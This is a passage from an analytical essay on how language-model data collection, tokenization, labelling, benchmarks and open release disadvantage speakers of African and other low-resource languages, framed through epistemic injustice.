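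Basing the filters on Wikipedia is a sensible way to handle a thousand languages, and the filters improved results in all nine languages used for development. But it also makes encyclopaedia articles the standard for good writing. A song lyric, a market price list or a chat between farmers can fail the filters because its lines are short or its words repeat. Some Wikipedias also contained so much English that English words got onto the automatic lists of common words, and the team had to correct for this.

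The comparisons also give some evidence that local judgement helps. *FineWeb2* produced better models than earlier multilingual collections in 11 of the 14 languages tested. In some languages, though, a collection made for that language alone did better, and native speakers had often designed those collections.

*FineWeb2* covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents. In 70 per cent of the combinations, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Bible translations are often the work of missionaries, and their vocabulary has little to do with fertiliser, mobile money or antenatal care. The model is therefore trained on few of the words that speakers use for these everyday subjects. This could contribute to hermeneutical injustice, because users' concepts had little part in forming the model.

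### Paying more for the same sentence

A model reads and writes tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. A program called a tokenizer divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which its developers build from sequences that appear often in a sample of text. English dominates most samples, so common English words usually take one token each, while a word in a rare script may take ten.

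Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, compared the number of tokens per word in English and 19 African languages, using sentences with the same meaning. On the tokenizer that GPT-5 uses, English averages 1.22 tokens per word, Yoruba 2.26 and Amharic 8.97. All 19 African languages needed more tokens per word than English on each of the 11 tokenizers in the main study.

The sentence "The boy has had a fever since yesterday" has eight words, or about 10 tokens. Its Amharic translation, ልጁ ከትናንት ጀምሮ ትኩሳት አለው, has five words, or about 45 tokens. These token counts are estimates based on each language's average, so the exact counts will differ.

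Commercial providers charge by the token. At the GPT-5 price Somide uses, 2.50 dollars per million input tokens, reading a million such sentences would cost about 25 dollars in English and 112 in Amharic. The context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, is also measured in tokens. A 128,000-token window would hold about 13,100 copies of the English sentence and 2,850 of the Amharic one. A clinic's chatbot would therefore have to drop the early part of a conversation much sooner in Amharic.

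The Amharic sentence costs about four and a half times as much, less than Somide's ratio of 7.36, because that ratio compares tokens per word and Amharic fits more meaning into each word. Somide's estimate for a chatbot handling a million queries a month also assumes the same number of words in every language. It comes to 183,000 dollars a year in English, 339,000 in Yoruba and 1.35 million in Amharic. If five Amharic words carried the same meaning as eight English ones, the Amharic bill would be about 840,000 dollars. That would still be a serious obstacle for an Ethiopian start-up, especially as it pays in dollars and earns in birr.

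Developers can reduce the number of extra tokens that some languages need. Google's Gemma 4 uses only 3.04 tokens per Amharic word, about a third as many as GPT-5's tokenizer. But it brings almost no reduction for N'Ko, a script for the Manding languages of West Africa, although it has the largest vocabulary in the comparison. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a much smaller vocabulary but needs about a third fewer tokens for N'Ko than any of the others. Somide attributes this to Qwen's vocabulary covering some N'Ko characters, so a vocabulary's contents matter as well as its size.

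### Whose judgement the labels carry

A model trained on web text can continue a passage, and developers then use human judgements to shape how it answers questions. OpenAI described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers from best to worst. The company trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then adjusted the main model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI later used much the same method for ChatGPT.

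Much of the outside judgement comes in through the instructions given to labellers. OpenAI's researchers wrote guidelines on what made an answer helpful, truthful and harmless, and chose contractors partly by how closely their labels matched the researchers' own. In a survey of 19 contractors, Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22 per cent each, ahead of Americans at 17 per cent. The project employed many people from the Global South, but selected them partly for their agreement with a standard set in San Francisco. Over 96 per cent of the text was English.

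Suppose a user asks how to refuse a cousin who wants to borrow money. A contractor in Dhaka may think a good answer should start with what family members owe one another. If the guidelines favour direct help, a contractor who wants to keep the job will rank the direct answer higher. The contractor has a sound concept of family obligation but can't apply it under the employer's rules. That comes close to contributory injustice, although the researchers may never have known what they were excluding.

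Disagreement among the people who rate answers is also lost, because the reward model gives each answer a single score. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group of contractors, researchers and customers, not to human values in general.

Few of these workers get public credit. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that Kenyan employees of the outsourcing company Sama had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a filter for toxic text. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for their pay and mental health support. The 2022 paper thanked OpenAI's contractors by name, but that does not make up for their having no say over the guidelines.

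Ortiz Suarez and colleagues offered authorship to anyone who annotated at least 100 documents for *CommonLID*. For languages with fewer documents than that, annotating all of them was enough. This suited volunteers who work in research and value publications. Someone who reads abusive text all day in Nairobi would probably care more about wages and counselling.

### Tests written somewhere else

Developers make most of the decisions above using tests, keeping the filter or threshold that raises the score. Penedo and colleagues examined 197 tests in nine languages and kept 84. Many of the tests were machine translations, some with English words left in the questions, and others were so hard that small models could only guess. Languages without a usable test don't affect how developers tune their tools.

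Even a perfect translation of a test keeps the original choice of questions. MMLU, a widely used set of English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, includes questions on American law and history. A Yoruba translation of those questions still tests knowledge of the United States.

In *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), annotators read 2,850 questions and judged that 28 per cent required knowledge of a specific culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that needed geographical knowledge, 84.9 per cent concerned North America or Europe. The ranking of models changed when the team scored culturally specific and general questions separately, so a health ministry that relies on a single average can choose the wrong model.

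*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on everyday matters such as food, sport and family, using questions and answers supplied by people in 16 countries and regions. On short-answer questions, GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored 57 percentage points higher for the place where it did best than for the place where it did worst. For places where people speak low-resource languages, the models did better in English than in the local language, so a Hausa speaker could have got a better answer about Hausa customs by asking in English.

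Newer models would probably do better on both tests, but recent results for low-resource languages are scarce, and much of the published evidence covers models that companies have since replaced. Somide compiled scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on reading, knowledge and mathematics tests in 15 African languages. Its average score was 74.4 in Swahili, 69.1 in Hausa, 59.3 in Amharic, 45.2 in Lingala and 37.0 in Wolof. It scored 32.7 on the Lingala reading test, where guessing gives about 33 per cent.

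Open models were further behind in African languages than proprietary ones. IrokoBench reported in 2025 that, on English tests translated by people into African languages, the best open model it tested, Google's Gemma 2 27B, reached 63 per cent of GPT-4o's performance.

These tests consist largely of translated questions with one correct answer, so they do not measure whether a model can follow a regional dialect, handle a sentence that switches between Wolof and French, or give advice that makes sense in a village clinic. The scores Somide compiled include none for Tigrinya, Bambara or N'Ko.

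### African Next Voices

One response is to collect new data. African Next Voices, the project that produced the Kenyan recordings described earlier, concentrates on speech because many African languages have far more speakers than writers. In September 2025 the BBC reported that the project had recorded 9,000 hours in 18 languages over two years. According to Keren and colleagues, it eventually aims for tens of thousands of hours in up to 20 languages.

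The work has three centres:

- Maseno University leads the Kenyan work.
- Data Science Nigeria covers Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and Bambara, a language of Mali.
- The University of Pretoria leads on seven South African languages, including isiZulu, Setswana and Tshivenda.

Speakers read prompts and talk freely about everyday life, health, money and farming. The teams obtain informed consent, pay contributors and transcribe the recordings under guidelines written for each language. Okorie, whose work on unequal licences appeared earlier, co-wrote *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the South African recordings, so the team included a legal scholar as well as engineers.

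The collection is large compared with earlier African ones. Wanzare and colleagues list 177 hours for a corpus of Swahili, Dholuo and Luhya, and just over 24 hours for Bemba, a Zambian language. Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, had 1,183 validated hours on Common Voice, a volunteer project run by the Mozilla Foundation.

At 120 words a minute, however, complete transcripts of the 9,000 hours would come to only about 65 million words, or 3.6 million per language, while training runs for large language models typically use trillions of tokens. The recordings can make a real difference to speech recognition, which needs much less data, but they cannot make up for the shortage of web text.

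Local teams also have to simplify. The Bambara team recorded 612 hours of speech from 512 speakers, and 423 hours remained in the subsets prepared for training after cleaning. The team deliberately limited the range of accents, keeping to southern Mali near the capital, because it wanted uniform data that would be easier to train on. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* concedes that a representative collection would include regional accents and speech that mixes languages. Local control did not prevent this loss, but the people who made the decision knew the language and explained their choice.

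### The view that larger models will solve it

Some people expect the problem to shrink without special effort, because a larger model can transfer what it has learned in English to other languages and may need only a little text to pick up a new one. Some evidence supports this. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on identifying African languages, GPT-4o scored 57.3 and the newer GPT-5 scored 66.6. In the IrokoBench study, larger English-centred models also did better when the team first translated the questions into English.

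GPT-5 still did much worse than GlotLID, a far smaller program that anyone can download, which scored 90.6. The comparison favours GlotLID somewhat, because it learned many languages from Bible text, which was also part of the combined test. On 76 better-supported languages, GPT-5 almost matched it, scoring 91.8 against 93.5, so its general ability helped least with the languages that had the least data.

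GPT-4o scored twice as high in Swahili as in Wolof, with the same computing power behind it. Somide found almost no relation between a language's token cost and the model's accuracy in it, and suggests that the amount of training text explains the accuracy. Amharic has a high token cost but a fair amount of news and religious writing online, while Wolof has a low token cost and little text.

Some gains that seem to come from scale depended on deliberate choices. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta cut the token rate for Ethiopian scripts from 9.26 times the English rate to 3.24 times by using a larger vocabulary and ten times as much multilingual training text.

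Individual failures are weak evidence either way. In Undark's *When AI Doesn't Understand You*, Angelo Valerio Toma describes giving a chatbot a Wolof proverb in May 2025 and getting an answer in broken French. A current model may handle that proverb well. The scale argument is most convincing for tasks like this, where the model needs a general grasp of a language and some text in that language exists.

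It is weaker on knowledge that nobody has written down, and scale has no effect on who writes the labelling guidelines. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that developing countries do not need to build giant general-purpose models but must adapt the AI tools they import to local languages and institutions. That seems a fair reading of the evidence so far.

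### What publication would repair

Publishing code, weights and data has different effects at each stage.

| Stage | What publication makes possible | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | With the corpus, speakers can see which sites are missing and suggest others | Speech and writing that never went online |
| Sorting | With the identifier and its training data, speakers can find errors and retrain it | Languages with no labelled examples |
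| Filtering | With the code and the unfiltered text, a local team can apply its own rules | The time and storage this takes |
| Splitting into tokens | With the tokenizer, builders can compare costs before they choose a model | The vocabulary of a model already trained |
| Labelling | With the guidelines and rankings, outsiders can dispute them | The labellers' pay, and their lack of say at the time |
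| Testing | With the questions, speakers can point out those that make no sense locally | The shortage of tests that start from local life |

*FineWeb2* shows how much openness can offer when developers take it seriously. Penedo and colleagues published the code, the tests, the finished collection and a version from before the quality filters. A Tanzanian team could use that earlier version of the Swahili text and keep the song lyrics. It would have to go back to Common Crawl's archives, which are also free, to recover pages that the language identifier had rejected. But the October 2026 archive alone contains 371 tebibytes uncompressed, so the team would need a good connection and a lot of storage.

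Openness clearly makes tokenizers easier to compare. Somide could compare 11 of them in detail because their developers had published them, but could obtain only token counts for Claude and Gemini, whose tokenizers Anthropic and Google do not publish. A builder in Addis Ababa can use the comparison to choose Gemma 4 for Amharic. A builder working in N'Ko can choose Qwen 3 but will still pay about six times the English rate, because adding N'Ko to a finished model's vocabulary requires further training.

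A model's weights alone do not show which pages a filter removed, what guidelines the labellers read, or how often they disagreed. A group in Dakar can download a model and train it on Wolof text, but the model will keep many of the preferences it learned from the original labellers' rankings unless the group can pay Wolof speakers to produce new rankings.

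## How a model's answers can wrong people as knowers

A language model writes as fluently about subjects its training text barely covers as about those it covers well, so users see little sign of the losses that build up while developers collect, filter and label data. Some of the resulting answers are simply mistakes, but others may wrong someone as a knower.

### Four kinds of generative injustice

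*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) divides these wrongs into four kinds. Two of them, amplified and manipulative testimonial injustice, concern whom people believe. The other two, hermeneutical ignorance and access injustice, concern the concepts and information people can use. All three researchers had posts at Google or Google DeepMind.

Amplified testimonial injustice starts with training text from the web, which contains prejudices about who is worth believing. A model that reproduces them can spread them to a very large audience. The injustice also requires readers to give the model more credit than it deserves, so that its version outweighs the accounts of the people it contradicts. In January 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked GPT-3.5 for 100 false narratives, and it produced 80. One request was for a Chinese Communist Party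 denial that the state interns Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of north-west China. The model wrote about "vocational education and training centers", contradicting the many Uyghurs who have described their detention. The testers asked for propaganda, so the same denial in answer to a neutral question would be a clearer case.

In manipulative testimonial injustice, someone deliberately uses a model to discredit people. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) gives the example of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 Grok made remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that Musk has at times endorsed. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The remarks put an apparently neutral source at odds with South Africans who knew the claim to be false.

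Hermeneutical ignorance occurs when a model lacks the context to portray people properly and uses someone else's context instead. In 2023, a blogger discussed images from the generator Midjourney of a time traveller taking group selfies through history. Everyone smiled broadly at the camera in the modern American way, even Aztec warriors standing beside Spanish conquistadors, which made a violent conquest look cheerful. Kay and colleagues add that developers and the people who rate outputs may share the misunderstanding and so fail to notice it.

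Access injustice occurs when people get worse or different information because of who they are or what language they speak. The standard example uses an older model. In *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish ones. Estimates were 27 per cent (±11 points) lower in the attacker's language than in the other language. Some answers denied that an attack had happened.

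### Generative hermeneutical erasure

Mollema adds a further kind, "generative hermeneutical erasure", and describes it as the automation of epistemicide. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most training text divides up the world in Western terms.
2. A model uses those terms by default and does not mark them as anyone's in particular, so they look neutral.
3. People who rely on models for teaching and search come to think in those terms.
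4. Other ways of making sense of life fall out of use.

Mollema's main example comes from the Akan people, who live mostly in Ghana. Akan thought includes *okra*, which gives life to the body; *sunsum*, an activating principle in the person; *mogya*, the blood that makes humans social; and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, what drives a person, why humans are social and how fatherhood shapes children. None of the answers used the Akan concepts. The model could probably have defined all four words on request, but Mollema objects that it does not reason with them unprompted.

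Mollema does not want every answer to follow Akan ideas, which makes it hard to say what a good answer would look like. An answer that surveyed every tradition would be unusable. More modestly, the model could mention that it is answering from biology, or ask what sort of explanation the user wants.

One objection is that people everywhere share a great deal of knowledge. For example, drivers in Accra and Amsterdam both know what "E" on a fuel gauge means. Mollema replies that this shared knowledge is safe because it is common in the training text, while rare and local knowledge is at risk. The reply is fair, but it leaves open how much rare knowledge people lose.

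Another of Mollema's examples fits less well. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refused to tell reporters who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is. That looks like censorship, which needs a political remedy rather than more text about him.

Anyone with access to a chatbot can test whether it leaves out certain concepts or treats different peoples alike. Finding out whether users then change how they think requires experiments with people, and finding out whether a concept dies out takes years. Mollema offers evidence of the model's defaults but none that concepts are disappearing.

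### Stories about South Africans and questions about development

In a small South African study, *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) tested the defaults of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. They collected 112 answers between September 2025 and February 2026. Each chatbot completed two stories for each of 12 names, one about getting out of bed and one about collecting a school-leaving certificate, for a total of 96 stories. The other 16 answers were to four questions about development, such as "How can African countries achieve development?"

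Characters with Black African names tended to live in townships or on the edges of cities, worry about money and depend on their families' sacrifices. In ChatGPT's story, Mthokozisi whispers an encouragement to himself in isiZulu before starting his day. A character with the Afrikaner name Schalk gets a month-by-month plan that ends with joining the engineering society. The stories tended to focus on male characters' plans and female characters' feelings. The fathers of Black male characters were often dead or missing.

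The answers about development drew on mainstream development economics. None mentioned Frantz Fanon, Samir Amin, or the theory, associated with the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney, that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment. One of the 16 answers mentioned the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, a critic of aid.

The study is only suggestive, as McKenna and Tshuma acknowledge. They read the answers closely but did not count features, and with one story for each combination of name, prompt and chatbot, chance variation could explain some contrasts. They also do not report how many European or American theorists the answers named. If there were almost none, the absence of Fanon would reflect the style of chatbot answers more than their treatment of African thought. Still, the missing explanation matters more than the missing names. When a student asks why some countries are poor, the answer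 should present colonial rule as one of the main proposed explanations, not just mention it in a passing caveat.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested for sameness on a larger scale by putting the same questions to models for each of 14 Arabic-speaking countries. In English, all 14 countries received identical answers on 46.5 per cent of questions. In Arabic, the figure rose to 66.5 per cent, and the answers for Iraq and Sudan were nearly the same. Some of this agreement may be accurate, since the countries have things in common, but that does not explain the increase, because only the language of the questions changed. A local-language interface therefore does not guarantee local answers.

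There is some evidence that defaults affect users. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha published an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts on cultural subjects, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles. This supports part of Mollema's third step, but changing how someone writes in one session is a much smaller effect than removing a concept from a culture.

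### Answers that depend on the language

Nobody appears to have repeated the airstrike test on current models. The closest recent study, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), covers opinions about the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin gave GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 statements, half pro-Russian and half pro-Ukrainian, in 112 languages, ten times each, for 67,200 scores. For each language, Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a balance between −100 and 100.

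Answers in every language leaned towards Ukraine, but by different amounts. The balance was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. The weakest lean, −27.3, was in Sango, a national language of the Central African Republic. When Chupilkin grouped the languages by country, the balances followed political divisions. Countries whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers gave Ukraine more aid relative to their economies (a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors).

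Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in many languages may have entered the training data, but did not trace any through it. Poor language ability could also explain the results for some languages. A model that handles Sango badly may give scores nearer the middle because it interprets the statements poorly, which would produce a weak lean without any Russian influence. Either way, someone who asks in Sango gets a different picture of the war from someone who asks in Swedish, and neither is likely to know it. Steinert similarly said of the airstrike study, in a University of Zurich press release, that most users would find such biases difficult to detect.

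Answers can also differ when their facts are accurate. In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), a test of whether models give the same facts to users from different backgrounds, scores varied most on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The Chinese model Qwen 3 gave one answer that focused on Arab leaders' rejection of the United Nations partition plan, and another that focused on Jewish and Arab nationalists both seeking self-determination in the same territory. Both points are true, but they invite different conclusions about who was responsible.

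### Answers that depend on the speaker

The evidence most relevant to testimonial injustice comes from tests that keep the content the same and change its source. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), researchers gave models contradictory information in two languages and counted how often a model chose the same language's version regardless of which came first. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, preferred the Chinese version to the Russian one 76 times and the Russian to the Chinese 9 times. It also preferred Chinese to English, by 46 to 6. The test shows how speakers could lose credibility because of their language, though it covered only Chinese, German, English, Russian and Turkish and so provides no direct evidence about languages such as Hausa or Quechua.

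*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tested whether models changed their labels for reports of conflict in West Africa when told where a report came from. The open model Olmo changed 36.7 per cent of labels and Mistral 16.7 per cent. Two models adapted for African conflict data, AfroConfliLLAMA and AfroConfliBERT, changed 5 per cent and none. The samples were small, and the confidence interval for Olmo runs from 25 to 50 per cent. A changed label shows only that the source matters. To show testimonial injustice, the changes would have to favour some sources over others, such as the army over villagers.

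Users can also push a model into casting doubt on witnesses. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) covers requests about documented atrocities, including one to present the Srebrenica genocide as still debated by scholars. Most model configurations failed 13 to 20 per cent of the time under ordinary conditions. When users asked for "both sides" or said the matter was purely academic, the five worst-affected configurations failed 87 to 100 per cent of the time. Even-handedness about an atrocity that courts have established turns survivors' testimony into one opinion among several, though it is a sensible default for contested politics. These failures fit the account by Kay and colleagues better than the NewsGuard test does, because a user who asks for balance may not intend to deceive anyone.

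### Answers that depend on the place

Disaster response is a case with direct material stakes. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed 27 models satellite images from 43 disasters and asked whether any buildings were damaged. They kept the image and question the same and changed only one sentence, which named a place.

| What the request named | False alarms on intact buildings | Damage found where it existed |
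|---|---|---|
| No place | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place of the disaster | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

False alarms rose most for south-western Haiti, which had an earthquake in 2021, by 28.6 percentage points. The port of Beirut came second. Naming a place without a well-known disaster had the opposite effect, and models missed more of the real damage. In a simulated choice between two sites, the models sent a rescue team to the intact site 10.6 points more often when only that site had the famous name.

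Fame explained much of the effect, which grew with how much a model had learned about a disaster, so the bias was not simply against the Global South. Chen and colleagues warn that it could send rescuers to intact areas with famous disasters and away from real damage elsewhere. This would harm some places in the Global South, but it could also harm a town in a rich country that has no famous disaster.

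### Measuring a shortfall

Studies like these use different measures, so it is hard to compare one harm with another. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose a common form. They take something that matters to people as knowers, such as credibility or access to concepts, and compare the ideal amount, I\*, with the actual amount, I:

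Δ = |I\* − I|

For testimonial injustice, I\* is how reliable a speaker is and I is how much credibility the speaker receives. For hermeneutical injustice, I\* is the stock of concepts available in principle and I is what a person can reach in practice. Quaresmini and colleagues then apply measures economists use for income. The Gini index takes the average gap between all pairs of people and divides it by twice the mean. It is zero when everyone has the same amount.

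Suppose a Kenyan clinic has a chatbot and 100 patients, of whom 80 speak Swahili and 20 speak Maasai. The good is the share of a patient's health questions that the chatbot answers correctly, and the ideal is 0.9 for everyone. Swahili speakers get 0.8 and Maasai speakers 0.3, so they fall short by 0.1 and 0.6. The mean is 0.7. There are 1,600 pairs of one Swahili and one Maasai speaker, each with a gap of 0.5. The Gini formula counts each pair twice, so the gaps add up to 3,200 × 0.5 = 1,600. Dividing by 2 × 100² × 0.7 = 14,000 gives a Gini index of about 0.11.

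| Case | Swahili shortfall | Maasai shortfall | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Swahili speakers at 0.8, 20 Maasai speakers at 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| The same scores, but 95 Swahili speakers and 5 Maasai speakers | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| The chatbot gets worse and both groups score 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the second case, the index falls as the minority shrinks, although each Maasai speaker is as badly served as before. In the third, the index shows perfect equality because everyone is equally badly served. An auditor would need to publish each group's shortfall beside any overall index.

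Quaresmini and colleagues also recommend using several indices together. They simulated a social network of 100 users in two equal groups. Having the platform boost one group's influence made the groups more separated in the attention they received. Boosting random users raised overall inequality more but did not increase the separation in the same way.

The ideal is the hardest value to choose. A developer could say that the right benchmark for Maasai is what the existing Maasai data allow, perhaps 0.35, which would cut the shortfall from 0.6 to 0.05 without any change to the chatbot. The formula usefully makes that choice visible but provides no basis for choosing one benchmark over another. Because it takes an absolute value, too much credibility and too little can also produce the same number. Quaresmini and colleagues accept that their measure does not capture the whole wrong, and they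 count a shortfall as an injustice only when it is systematic and follows identity-based prejudice.

### Whether the framework adds anything to "bias"

A sceptic can say that most of these findings can be described without philosophy, and that "epistemic injustice" may only be a grander name for problems AI researchers already have terms for. Chen and colleagues describe their finding as a form of allocational bias, meaning that a system's errors steer resources towards some people and away from others. AI researchers also have established terms for stereotyped portrayals and for services that work worse for some groups.

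Concepts like hermeneutical injustice are most useful when a model's answers contain no errors to count. The answers about development that McKenna and Tshuma collected were largely accurate summaries of mainstream economics, so they would pass an audit of error rates. We need such a concept to explain what is wrong when a student in Makhanda gets a correct answer that leaves out the main African explanations. Quaresmini and colleagues make a similar point about social platforms, where a ranking system can promote good posts by men and women at equal rates and still concentrate authority in a few people over time.

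The framework also separates two faults that are both called "bias" but need different remedies. More Kurdish text may supply missing casualty counts, but it does little if officials trust the chatbot over Kurdish witnesses.

Some cases fit more than one of these categories. Kay and colleagues class the airstrike figures as access injustice, but they explain the wrong by saying that low casualty counts reduce the credibility of people who criticise the attack. That is testimonial injustice by their own definition. Mollema's taxonomy gives each concept only one parent, for simplicity, so it has no good place for mixed cases, though he accepts that some may need more than one label. Some examples can be described in plainer language. Kay and colleagues cite African American users who had to change how they spoke to get voice-controlled devices to follow their commands. Saying that the devices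 work badly for Black users is enough to explain what happened and why it is unfair.

### Testimonial injustice without prejudice

Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced hearer. It is not obvious that a language model is a hearer or has prejudices, so some of the examples may misuse the term.

Kay and colleagues place the prejudice in the training text and the credibility judgement in the human reader. On their account, a model can pass on an injustice as a rumour does, and the wrong is complete when someone believes the model over the witness. This account fits the Uyghur example if someone reads the denial and then doubts a former detainee. If nobody does, the model's output is harmful, but no one has yet lost credibility.

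In *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, Miragoli (2024) argues that developers' prejudices cannot be the only cause. Machine-learning systems tend to treat information as relevant simply because it is common, which Miragoli calls epistemic conformism. A person with an unusual story therefore does badly even if everyone involved means well. Miragoli imagines an automated system rejecting a true and complete asylum application from Negasi, a young Ethiopian who has reached Germany through Sudan, Chad and Libya. Here the machine does act as a hearer, because an official decision depends on how it treats Negasi's words.

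The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2012 that institutions can wrong people as knowers even when no individual is prejudiced. In her example, an office trusts applicants who write standard grammar. The rule may seem reasonable, but it penalises people whom society denied a good education. A model that gives less weight to claims in one language could work the same way.

These replies show that the harm does not depend on the machine being prejudiced. They leave open who is to blame, and the most natural answer is the organisation that decided to treat the output as a verdict. Calling the model unjust can distract from that organisation. In Miragoli's example, it would be more accurate to say that the German asylum office wronged Negasi by means of a model.

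### Whether missing data is an injustice or only a gap

Every model lacks data on something, but not every gap wrongs someone. Fricker gave the example of a person with an illness that doctors do not yet understand. The lack of a concept for the illness harms this person badly, but the cause is bad luck. Hermeneutical injustice also requires that society has kept a group from helping to form shared concepts.

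By that standard, the history of the gap matters. The shortage of text in African languages is partly a result of colonial policy, so it is not just bad luck. The missed damage in Chen and colleagues' study is harder to classify. A village may be obscure because the press ignores its country or because little has happened there. Only the first case resembles an injustice, though a late rescue does the same harm in both.

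Whether a developer knows about a gap also matters. A gap that nobody has noticed may be innocent, but once speakers have pointed it out and offered a remedy, refusing to act starts to look like contributory injustice. Developers would not have to fix every gap at once, and a small laboratory may have good reason to work on Hausa before Sango. But it would still have to answer the complaint from Sango speakers and stop advertising the model as suitable for their language.

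The Australian philosopher David Coady treats credibility and the power to shape concepts as goods that a society can distribute unfairly, like income. On a distributive account like his, if Maasai speakers have far less than their fair share, that is an injustice whatever its history. Fricker had rejected this view of credibility in 2007, arguing that hearers should simply believe people as far as the evidence warrants, so there is nothing to divide up. Her objection is strong for a conversation between two people, because believing one speaker takes nothing from another, but weaker for AI platforms. A chatbot's answer has room for only a few explanations of poverty, so if the World Bank's explanation takes up all the space, there is none left for Rodney's.

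The distributive view risks counting nearly every unequal service as an epistemic injustice. A better test for AI combines the two views. The platform's operator should explain any unequal share, which becomes an injustice if the explanation depends on the group's exclusion or if the operator knew of the problem and could reasonably have reduced it. Under this test, some of the harms described above would count as injustices and others as ordinary faults that still need repair.

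### What open weights and data would change

Outsiders can find many of these harms without open models. Chen and colleagues found the place-name effect in 13 proprietary models just by sending them images and questions, and Chupilkin tested three commercial systems in the same way.

Openness helps researchers find the cause. Chen and colleagues could measure what a model had learned about a disaster only in open-weight models, because their method needs the probability the model assigns to each token. They found that the place name left these models' representation of the image intact but, in the middle layers, pushed the answer towards damage. If training data were also published, researchers could check whether wartime propaganda explains the Ukraine results. Chupilkin cites a 2026 *Nature* study by Hannah Waight and colleagues that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training datasets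 and showed that further training on it shifts a model's answers.

None of the common safeguards that Chen and colleagues tried removed the place-name effect without making models miss real damage or leave many cases unanswered. Open models raised more false alarms than proprietary ones, with or without a place name. Of the models in the West African test, Olmo changed its labels most often when researchers added a source, even though its makers publish its training data as well as its weights.

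The West African results also contain the best evidence that openness can help to correct a model. When researchers framed a report to discredit one side, AfroConfliLLAMA, an adaptation of Meta's open-weight Llama, changed 5 per cent of its labels, while Llama changed 17.5 per cent. The samples were small, so the difference could be due to chance, and a label that stays the same can still be wrong. If the difference is real, people who know a region can use published weights to build a model that is less affected by such framing. Only analysts who switch to the adapted model would benefit, because the original would not change.

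## What open release provides, and who can use it

Researchers could adapt Llama to make AfroConfliLLAMA because Meta had published its weights. With a proprietary model, they could have done only what the owner's service allowed. What people can do with a published model depends on which parts the developer releases and whether they can pay for the work involved.

### What each kind of release allows

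Suppose the doctoral student in Nairobi wants a language model that handles Dholuo. With open weights, the student can run a model on a private computer, keep users' messages there, compress the model to fit cheaper hardware and train it further on Dholuo text. But the student cannot see what the developer trained it on. If the model keeps misreading a Dholuo word, the student can't tell whether the word was misspelled in the training text or missing from it. The licence may also set limits. Meta's Llama licences ban some uses and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

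Open-source AI gives the student more. The usual reference point is the Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) summarises it as requiring a developer to release the code, the parameters and information about the data, so that anyone is free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must say where to get any data that is public or for sale, but only has to describe data it cannot share. When the OSI checked existing models, Olmo passed and Llama 2 did not.

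If the developer also publishes the full corpus, the student can search it for Dholuo pages, count them and see which websites they came from.

| What the student wants to do | Open weights | Open-source AI under the OSI definition | Open-source AI with the full corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model offline and adapt it | Yes, within the licence | Yes, for any purpose | Yes, for any purpose |
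| See how the developer filtered the data | Only if the developer explains it | Yes, from the code and the description | Yes, and compare the result |
| Check whether the developer used a particular Dholuo broadcast | No | Only if the developer lists the source | Yes |
| Remove some material and train again from the start | No | Only with data that others can still obtain | Yes, with enough computing power |

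The last row is mostly theoretical for a student, because training a large model from the start can cost millions of dollars.

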